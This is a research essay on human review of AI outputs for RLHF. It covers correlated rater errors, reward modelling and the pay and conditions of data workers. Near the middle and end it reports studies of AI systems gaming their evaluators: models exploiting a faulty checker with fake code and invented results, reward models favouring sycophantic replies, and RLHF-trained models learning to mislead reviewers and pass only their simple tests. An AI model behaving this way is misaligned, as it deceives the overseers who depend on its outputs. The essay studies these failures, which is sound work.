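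A standard formula estimates how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of reviewers. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a very large panel is equivalent to only about ten independent reviewers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. Human annotators of the same items were equivalent to 5.79 independent judges.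 But the answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake made by most people would have counted as correct.

Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who rank answers for RLHF. In a hypothetical example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, which makes them worth about 48 independent raters.

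Shared errors can increase even while individuals improve. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had AI help during training became more accurate, whether or not they had the AI later. They also shared more errors than those who had AI help only while doing the task, which limited the benefit of pooling their judgments. In a second study, AI help during earlier cases led to fewer shared errors once novices worked unaided, so the effect seems to depend on when people get help.

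### Why agreement is not accuracy

Companies often don't know the right answers, so they check whether reviewers agree. Two people who approved everything would agree on all 1,000 outputs, while two independent reviewers like A would agree on 91.1 percent and two like B on 90.6 percent.

Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0.38 for the two As and 0.06 for the two Bs, but it distinguishes the pairs only because the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both Bs copied their flags from the same AI system, kappa would be 1, and they would still miss 35 errors.

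Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when reviewers see the same suggestions. Groups of five people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In 8 percent of cases without suggestions, all five people chose a label that GPT-4 had also chosen. When the software had already highlighted GPT-4's labels, this happened in 38 percent of cases.

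The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had read its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The higher agreement doesn't show that the suggestions improved the labels, since people would also have agreed more if they had followed bad suggestions. Some suggestions may still have helped, and the themes were partly a matter of interpretation.

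The same can happen on tasks that have a right answer. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), pathologists used AI to help them find dividing cells, and the AI's false detections increased agreement among them. Majority voting still reduced their over-reliance on the AI, but it can only correct a wrong suggestion when most reviewers reject it.

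Agreement is also a risky standard for choosing an AI reviewer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that common measures rely on majority labels and overlook what individuals contribute. Their test checks whether a model matches or outperforms a randomly chosen human annotator, for instance by coming closer to the majority. If the human annotators share a misconception, a model that shares it too will do well.

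### How reviewers' errors enter RLHF

The usual formula for turning reviewers' choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where P is the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B and d is A's score minus B's. Solving for d gives the difference in scores that best fits the choices: d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose reviewers sometimes click the wrong button, and that this reverses a share e of their choices at random. A recorded preference for A is then either a true one that survived or a preference for B that flipped:

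P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

Subtracting one half from each side gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below one half, the answer that most reviewers prefer stays ahead. If 70 percent prefer A and a fifth of the choices flip, 62 percent of the recorded choices favor A, and the difference in scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The developer can still be equally sure that A is ahead by collecting roughly three times as many comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 simulated comparisons, and learning followed the same trend as it did without the noise, with a slightly looser fit.

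A similar rule applies when reviewers approve or reject single answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. If errors are random, the training signal is multiplied by 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 0.76 for reviewer A and 0.26 for reviewer B. In theory, a model trained on B's approvals would learn the same lesson about three times more slowly than one trained on A's. In practice, random errors sometimes do more harm. One model collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were reversed, although another trained with 40 percent reversed still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without errors.

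More data do not remove systematic errors, however. Suppose nine in ten clinicians would choose the blunt answer about the swollen calf, which would put it 2.2 points ahead, but seven in ten of the actual reviewers choose the warm one. More comparisons from the same reviewers will only make the developer more confident that the warm answer should be 0.85 points ahead.

Training can then enlarge the mistake. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original version. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/λ), where d is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates that if reviewers choose one answer 53 percent of the time instead of 50, d rises by about 0.12. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, a model that originally gave both answers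 equally often would give the favoured one 77 percent of the time after training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models for this effect. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others. This is good evidence that training on the scores amplifies any bias they contain, but less direct evidence about the reviewers, because the study did not trace the bias back to their individual choices.

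Systematically approving wrong answers appears to be more dangerous than systematically rejecting right ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When it rejected right answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as good as before. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", they stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they learned to write imitation computer code with invented results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Human reviewers are less mechanical than this checker, but a model could similarly exploit a reviewer's habit of approving anything with confident wording or a list of references.

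*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that a stronger model that learns from a weaker one avoids some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Developers can also adjust for reviewers they have reason to doubt. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* extends the Bradley-Terry model with an estimate of how closely each reviewer's choice matches their real preference. The resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

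That adjustment requires some outside knowledge of which reviewers are reliable on which subjects. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers cannot reveal the different types of reviewer who made them. If only three in ten reviewers recognised the possible clot, the developer would see a 70 percent preference for the warm answer, and could not tell from those comparisons alone that the minority had noticed something the others missed.

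## How review work is organised and paid

Whom a developer hires and how it sets up their work affect how many reviewers recognise a possible clot. Critics say developers and their contractors have divided review into small, scripted tasks and made it cheap. Companies publish little about this, so most of the evidence comes from ethnographers, unions and journalists, who depend on the workers they can find and persuade to talk.

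Most of these sources also describe the work at a single point in time. They can show that a job is narrow, but not that it once required more skill, and rating chatbot answers was never a craft like the machinist's. Evidence that the same job changed over time is rarer and more useful for judging deskilling.

### Ghost work

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) describe the hidden human labour behind websites, apps and AI systems. They spent time with people who worked on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where companies post small jobs. Joan, in Houston, judged whether pictures that social media users had flagged were obscene. After years of practice, she could make about $40 in a ten-hour day. Justin labelled pictures of furniture. He got at most two sentences of instructions and had seconds to claim a task before somebody else did. He spent a long time on Google finding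 out what a camelback couch was, but earned nothing extra for the research because the platform paid by the task.

Gray and Suri give another example, partly imagined but based on workers they knew. Uber's software flags a driver whose morning selfie doesn't match the photo on file, and a worker in Hyderabad compares the two pictures while a timer runs down. She earns nothing if time runs out or if a second worker rejects her answer, and she has no real way to complain about a rejection.

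The people in these jobs were not necessarily unskilled. Kala, who sorted words and images for Microsoft's internal platform from her bedroom in Bangalore, had a degree in electrical engineering. She relied on her teenage sons for expertise the platform hadn't supplied, asking them whether unfamiliar English phrases were obscene. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey completed by more than 5,000 platform workers, many of whom were also highly educated.

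UCLA Anderson Review mentions a median wage of $1.77 an hour on MTurk, and The Nation gives an average of about $2. The Nation explains that paying by the task makes the hourly wage hard to see. A $50 assignment pays about $8.30 an hour if it takes six hours and about $3.10 if it takes sixteen, and a client who has never done the task may not know which estimate is closer.

### Whose answer counts as right

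In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) looked more closely at the instructions given to workers. They collected 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people at companies that buy this labour. The workers were on three platforms in Venezuela or at a firm in Buenos Aires that the researchers call Alamo. Most tasks involved labelling images or text to train AI systems, but some involved review. For example, raters compared lists of search suggestions, and Alamo's staff confirmed or corrected an automatic filter's decisions for an online marketplace.

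Workers usually chose from a fixed list of answers. Many tasks offered two, sometimes with a third for anything that fitted neither. The instructions often warned that poor answers would lead to a ban and no pay. The platforms' software repeated items to see whether workers were consistent, and compared their answers with gold items and with what most other workers had chosen. Workers wrote each other guides in Spanish explaining the tasks and how to keep their scores up. The guides must have helped people who could barely read the English instructions, but they probably also made different workers' mistakes more alike, which makes majority voting less useful.

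The client's answer could be strange. One worker said that a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. Another client's rules excluded an antisemitic cartoon about gas chambers from the category of racism. The instructions for a set of road images at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not those lying on it. Platform workers who noticed such problems generally had no way to tell the client. Workers at Alamo could tell a manager, but their concerns rarely went further.

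Some of this control has an ordinary justification, since a client may want uniform labels simply because the product needs them. A worker who labelled road scenes learned in training to "think like a machine", because a self-driving car cannot learn what a police car is if every labeller decides differently. A manager in Bulgaria said that most errors came from differing interpretations and misunderstood requirements, not from laziness. Miceli and Posada, however, use Michel Foucault's theory of power and mostly treat uniformity as obedience.

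Scripting was common but varied with the contract. On one project, Alamo's workers drew up the vehicle categories themselves. Alamo's largest client wrote instructions jointly with its managers and spent heavily on training. One of the three platforms let raters add comments, which could be substantial. Clients told the researchers that firms like Alamo cost more than platforms but supplied better data, partly because the same team stayed on a project.

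Pay was very low even when it exceeded the minimum wage. Alamo paid $1.70 an hour in 2019, the legal minimum in Argentina. Platform workers in Venezuela averaged about $20 a week, far more than the local minimum wage, which they put at about $1 a month. They therefore feared being banned from the platform, especially one diabetic worker who bought her insulin with the money.

Miceli and Posada recruited the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, so their study cannot show what share of the work was like this. They finished their fieldwork in 2021, before ChatGPT created much of today's demand for people to judge long answers.

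### Raters in the United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, covers more recent work in a rich country. AWU-CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union, is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company. TechEquity is an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, in jobs that included rating search results, evaluating chatbot answers and moderating content.

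Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Only 30 percent said they were paid while waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight hours a week waiting. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn $11.76 an hour once the waiting is counted. About a quarter of respondents were not paid for training, and just over half were not paid for the tests that decide who qualifies for a project.

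Of the 69 percent whose employer set estimated times for tasks, more than half said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A worker at Telus, one of the largest contractors, described getting five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A reviewer who took ten minutes got paid for five, so the nominally hourly pay worked like a piece rate. At $14 an hour, which another Telus worker reported earning, the task would pay $1.17 however long it took. On some projects at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, a task that ran over its limit expired and the worker got nothing.

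Only 14 percent of respondents thought their employer had made the performance standards completely clear, and only 13 percent said they always had adequate training for the tasks they received. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by someone without it. The worker said managers preferred to tell people to raise their average by completing more tasks rather than go through a proper appeal.

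One interviewee, a worker on Google projects, gave a rare account of her job changing. She had become good at judging a chatbot's answers for accuracy, relevance and tone, and enjoyed it. Then the tasks changed without warning, and she now does different ones each day that make little use of what she learned. The median respondent had been with their employer for only a year, so many may never have had time to build such skill.

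More than 60 percent of workers at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because the time was too short, so they had some ability to refuse work they couldn't do properly. Many workers also valued working from home and setting their own hours, particularly those with disabilities or young children.

The sample is a weak basis for percentages. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, where people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Some figures are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 19 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The descriptions of particular rules are better evidence, especially where people at different contracting companies describe similar timers.

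### The people who rate Google's answers

According to the union report, Google used to encourage raters to skip a specialised answer if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters who knew they lacked the expertise therefore began making decisions that might previously have gone to someone who had it.

Under the old rule, a rater without medical knowledge could have passed the answers about the swollen calf to someone else. Under the new one, the same rater could judge the writing and tone, on which the warm answer is better. This need not do harm if Google records tone and medical accuracy separately, because a layperson's view of tone is useful. If everything goes into one overall score, tone could easily outweigh accuracy about the clot.

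Many of Google's raters work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, or for one of its subcontractors. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises what some of them told the Guardian in September 2025. GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour. One said she had to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and that she imagined someone just diagnosed with it sitting in a car and searching for that information. A fact-checker in the union survey, who also worked on Google projects through GlobalLogic, had five minutes for each task and felt "like a factory worker for knowledge".

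Review work for Google was already poorly paid when its chatbot was still called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that people at two other contractors earned as little as $14 an hour at the time. Because the contractors differ, the two sets of figures don't show whether pay has risen.

Responding to the Guardian, Google said that its quality raters provide outside feedback that helps it measure how well its systems work, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a mistaken preference for warm answers would not directly affect a reward model.

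Ratings could still have an indirect effect. One Telus rater described ranking the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. If engineers use such comparisons to decide which version to release, bad ratings can lead them to release the worse one. The reply may also not cover everyone involved, since the rater in the Guardian's story both scored and edited answers.

Reporting a problem with the work may be harder than the instructions suggest. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a union complaint about GlobalLogic, which by the union's count manages about 1,800 people who rate, label and train for Google's AI products. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages on internal forums and fired a team's task lead for starting such discussions. Google replied that Hitachi employed these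 workers and was responsible for their conditions. Later that year, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs, and Goreja (2025) writes that many of them thought it was because they had complained about pay and conditions. These allegations concern labour rights, not wrong ratings. But someone who thinks that complaining about pay can get them fired may also hesitate to complain about a bad instruction, particularly when the company that can correct it is not their employer.

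### Reading ChatGPT conversations

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) examined leaked material on how OpenAI uses reviewers, including instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily. Each reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user wrote, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

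The same person works out what the question is and explains what is wrong with the answers, which takes more judgement than choosing between "racist" and "not racist". One guide defines an excellent reply as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. The reviewer must decide how much warmth is appropriate when the user may have a blood clot. Besides scoring replies, reviewers must escalate tasks that raise possible safety concerns or contain personal information.

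Project Lily is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the premise, that all review work consists of tiny scripted choices. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers can use the judgment the guide asks for, because a timer or a productivity target may discourage the careful thought that a guide calls for, as the American raters found.

The public knows these details only because someone leaked them. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on a setting that allows it, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. All three companies therefore still use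 human reviewers, but their disclosures concern privacy and don't cover the reviewers' qualifications or how long they have for each task.

### The market for experts

While these raters were describing five-minute tasks, investors were placing high values on companies that recruit professionals. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI, $10 billion for Mercor and $2.2 billion for Turing, which all hire white-collar workers to train AI systems, usually as contractors. Scale AI also recruits specialists through Outlier, where Nieman Lab found journalists, some with more than a decade of experience, who wrote prompts and graded answers for factual accuracy.

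OpenAI has bought this kind of work directly and through recruiters. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialised questions, such as how to test thousands of genetic variants for under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the start-up Handshake AI hired 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers for a project called Stagecraft, in occupations from soil science to commercial flying, at $50 to $500 an hour.

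Generalists can also earn more than the union's respondents did. Mercor's *Content Reviewer* (2026), a job advertisement, offered $50 an hour for checking AI outputs and did not require a particular profession. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, but describes even the most elite as expendable.

| Workers | Reported pay per hour | Source |
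|---|---|---|
| MTurk workers | about $2 on average | The Nation |
| US data workers | $15 median | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic raters for Google | $16 to $21 | Futurism |
| Generalist reviewers at Mercor | $50 advertised | Mercor |
| Specialists answering questions for OpenAI | $100 | The Information |
| Specialists on OpenAI's Stagecraft | $50 to $500 | Shopifreaks |

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable. The MTurk average is an estimate of what people earned for their time, whereas the expert rates are what a company offered or paid for approved hours. Recruiters also have a reason to publicise their best rates, and a union has a reason to publicise bad ones.

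Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Many contractors presumably work only a few hours on a given day or not at all, so a high hourly rate need not mean a high income.

Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. If a specialist on $50 an hour lost the same share of time, the real rate would be about $33, still more than twice the median in the American survey. Expert review is therefore not cheap, even if recruiters' advertised rates considerably overstate what reviewers earn.

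### Who controls the scoring sheet

Even expensive reviewers may have to follow a script. In its advertisement, Mercor asks for people who will follow complex guidelines precisely and stay accurate through repetitive, high-volume work. It also asks them to notice errors that others might miss and to report unclear instructions, though this doesn't show how much reviewers can change those instructions.

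*ProfBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models handle professional work, is at the other extreme. It recruited people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience. Each expert invented an assignment, wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria for a good response, and then judged the responses of three leading models against them. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. In Braverman's terms, each expert did both the planning and the execution, a combination he thought employers would try to prevent.

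Even here, the experts did not have the final say. The project marked 41.4 percent of their criteria as needing improvement at some stage. This could be the criticism any professional gets from a good editor or a way of making experts write what the client wants, depending on whether experts who disagreed could get the decision changed.

Like *ProfBench*, Stagecraft leaves much of the planning to the experts and the final approval to the company. The experts draw on their own occupations to invent a character, a goal and a realistic piece of work. Handshake then reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time before using it.

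Companies can also test how well experts follow instructions before they start. *Xpertbench* (2026), another benchmark built on professional tasks, required its experts to pass an examination in their field and then complete a trial under the project's instructions. The trial seems reasonable, since the results of an expert who ignored the scoring sheet could not be compared with anyone else's, but it means that the project selects for compliance as well as knowledge.

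Other experts use less of their expertise. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology but, on all but one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

Experts who write the criteria have more control, but they may lose it by writing them. A specialist who writes 60 criteria for a good answer supplies the kind of rules Taylor wanted, which a cheaper reviewer or a model can then apply, as happens in HealthBench. After that, the specialist is needed only for new questions or when the old criteria stop working.

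However, developers may keep needing experts to invent harder tasks as models master existing ones, and that work is hard to script. The growth of firms like Mercor is consistent with continued demand for experts. But the market is only a few years old, and nobody has followed the same group of experts for long enough to see whether their instructions are becoming stricter.

### How far the premise holds

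The premise that reviewers are being deskilled fits crowd platforms best. Gray and Suri, and separately Miceli and Posada, studied different platforms in different countries, and both pairs found tiny tasks, answers limited to fixed menus, very low pay and little chance to question a client. The main doubt is whether these platforms still supply many of the judgments behind the leading chatbots, because the detailed studies were done before those chatbots existed.

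Evidence from both the union and the Guardian shows that contracted raters, such as those at GlobalLogic and Telus, have low pay and tight deadlines. Many of these raters judge a whole answer and some rewrite it, which can take considerable skill, so it is less accurate to say that companies have divided their work into meaningless pieces. The bigger problem is that the work often has little to do with what the raters know, and Google's 2024 rule made that more likely. Surveys of workers cannot show whether deadlines and low pay make the ratings less accurate.

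The premise is about half right for Mercor's generalists and the contractors on Project Lily. Mercor's advertised pay is good and Project Lily's instructions require real judgment, but both groups apply standards that others set. The evidence for these workers is also the thinnest, consisting of one advertisement and one set of leaked documents.

Specialist review has clearly not become cheap. Specialists who write their own questions and criteria keep much of the discretion that critics say review work lacks, but those who fill in someone else's scoring sheet may have almost none, however well they are paid. None of this evidence covers nurses who approve drafts for a clinic or lawyers who do so for a firm, because they review AI outputs as part of another job.

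Developers rarely disclose how they divide questions among these groups, though the division may matter more than the average conditions in any one group. A company could pay doctors $150 an hour to write criteria for medical accuracy and pay raters $15 an hour to choose the reply with the better tone. If it sent the two answers about the swollen calf to the raters as a question of tone, the doctors would never see them.

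## Expertise: which errors reviewers miss

The harm from this depends on which errors the doctors would have caught and the raters would miss. Many errors in AI outputs may be no harder to spot than a wrong date, but others take specialist knowledge to see.

### Checking emissions tables

Beck and colleagues broke down reviewers' mistakes by type of error in an experiment on greenhouse-gas figures. Crowd workers from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a sentence above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the AI's figures themselves, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each one.

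Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its supply chain. Every screen also displayed the rules for a valid figure. For example, it had to cover the whole company and be a total in tonnes, not a percentage.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | What the reviewer had to do | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
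| A mistyped or invented number | Compare it with the table | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | Find the right cell | about 77% |
| A number that broke one of the rules | Understand the rule | 31% |
| Nothing, in a table from BlackBerry | Know two ways of counting Scope 2 emissions | 21% |

Participants did well when they only had to compare the figure with the table, and badly when they had to understand what the figure meant. They did worse than chance on the rule-breaking figures, so a majority vote would probably catch even fewer of them than individuals did.

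The BlackBerry figure was correct, but nearly four in five participants rejected it. To see that it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity using either the local grid's average or their own electricity contracts. A lack of knowledge can therefore lead reviewers to reject correct figures as well as miss errors.

These results are evidence against the idea that written instructions can replace expertise, because participants had the rules in front of them the whole time. Beck and colleagues chose the task partly because they thought it needed no specialist knowledge, but they later acknowledged that crowd workers were unlikely to know enough to judge the BlackBerry table. A developer could easily make the same misjudgment when deciding which questions to send to generalists.

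The evidence for each type of error is limited, however. No participant saw more than seven wrong figures. Accuracy was far lower on two tables, BlackBerry's and JetBlue's, than on the rest, so the 31 percent may come from JetBlue's table alone. The study also had no group of experts to compare with the crowd workers, although experts had determined the right answers beforehand. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and an accountant working that fast might have missed the same errors.

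Beck and colleagues think most participants were already making an effort and were limited by the difficulty of the task. The researchers offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but participants also spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

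Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a better opinion of AI missed more errors. The more sceptical participants raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. This may partly reflect the design of the test. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57 percent. Where nearly all outputs are right, the same suspicion could make a reviewer less accurate.

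Beck and colleagues are less consistent about the effect of requiring people to type in the correct value for each figure they reject. In the abstract, they warn that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. In the results, they describe a weak tendency, and the requirement's association with slightly higher accuracy disappeared when they controlled for participants' other characteristics. The abstract makes the requirement sound more harmful than it was, unless accepting a wrong figure matters much more than rejecting a correct one.

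They suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that nobody has a reason to approve a figure just to avoid extra work. But this would divide the job further, and it might lead to more false alarms. People who had to supply the right value raised fewer of them, perhaps because they discovered while looking for it that the AI's value was right.

### Twenty minutes of research

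A reviewer who lacks knowledge can sometimes look it up. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and money to do this than most raters get. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language that very few people know.

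Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4, but the lists did not help overall.

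The group with the list got 73 percent of the questions right, the group without it got 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone got 75 percent. Someone who copied GPT-4's answer every time would have done as well as the average participant without doing any research.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not enough to improve on GPT-4's own record.

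The participants' notes suggest that this happened because many of them treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A lawyer who can't find a rule may become suspicious, because a lawyer knows where it ought to be. Someone new to the subject doesn't know where to expect it, and may learn enough to follow an argument but not enough to see what is wrong with it.

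Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions using only web searches. They averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two got about 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50 and 58. Seeing the AI's answer first may help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones. The study can't establish this, because the web-search group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned. But the idea is worth testing, because a reviewer who mostly follows the model adds little as a check on it.

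### Did experience help?

One result in the same study counts against the premise that expertise matters. Participants reported whether they had professional experience in medicine or law and whether they had ever learned a constructed language. None of these had a significant effect on the probability they assigned to the right answers.

However, the study had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. At most 16 participants had medical experience, ten had legal experience and three had learned a constructed language. The study also defined experience loosely, counting medical students as having professional experience and people who had learned Esperanto as having relevant experience for Lojban.

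The analysis diluted any effect further. It estimated the benefit of medical experience across all the questions, although there is no reason to expect such experience to help with contract law. If surgery made up a quarter of the questions, and people with medical experience scored 12 points higher on those and no higher on the rest, their advantage over the whole test would be three points. The standard deviation of participants' scores was four to six points, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of that size. The analysis also pooled the estimates people gave before and after seeing GPT-4's answer, so it did not isolate their skill at checking.

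A 30-point advantage in surgery would probably have been visible, so the result is evidence against a very large benefit from loosely defined experience. It is only weak evidence about what would happen if a surgeon checked surgical advice, and Recchia and colleagues note that expert judges might be less prone to the bias they found.

### What people contribute

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that questioning the chatbot helped, for instance by asking for specific facts or cross-examining it. The transcripts cast doubt on this, at least for the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they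 sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. That would be enough for the pair to outperform either alone, even if nobody caught the chatbot's mistakes by questioning it. The transcripts can't prove this, since people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. On the questions about stories, the number of messages made no difference, which fits this explanation because participants didn't have time to read the whole story and so couldn't already know the answers.

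If the explanation is right, the participants helped most by knowing things the model did not. This supports the view that expertise matters, but it also suggests that fewer and fewer people will have the relevant kind. If a model knows more than nearly all its reviewers, few of them can contribute much in this way.

People without specialist knowledge can still catch some errors. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each ask the older GPT-3.5 about four similar questions, one of which it had answered wrongly when tested beforehand. On that question, 72 participants gave the right answer. For 20 of them, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. Another 40 noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from separate replies, or did both. These methods take patience and careful reasoning more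 than knowledge of law or surgery. They work only if the model's mistakes are inconsistent, and a more capable model could be consistently wrong.

### Answers that sound right

RLHF could make mistakes harder to see by removing the signs that reviewers look for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The table compares how often these reviewers approved wrong outputs from before and after RLHF. The paper calls this miss rate the false positive rate.

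| Task | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before, but reviewers approved their outputs more often. The reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. Those reading passages used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

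The programming task shows that training can teach a model to get past a particular method of checking. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for a program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that were hard to read and that passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's attempt.

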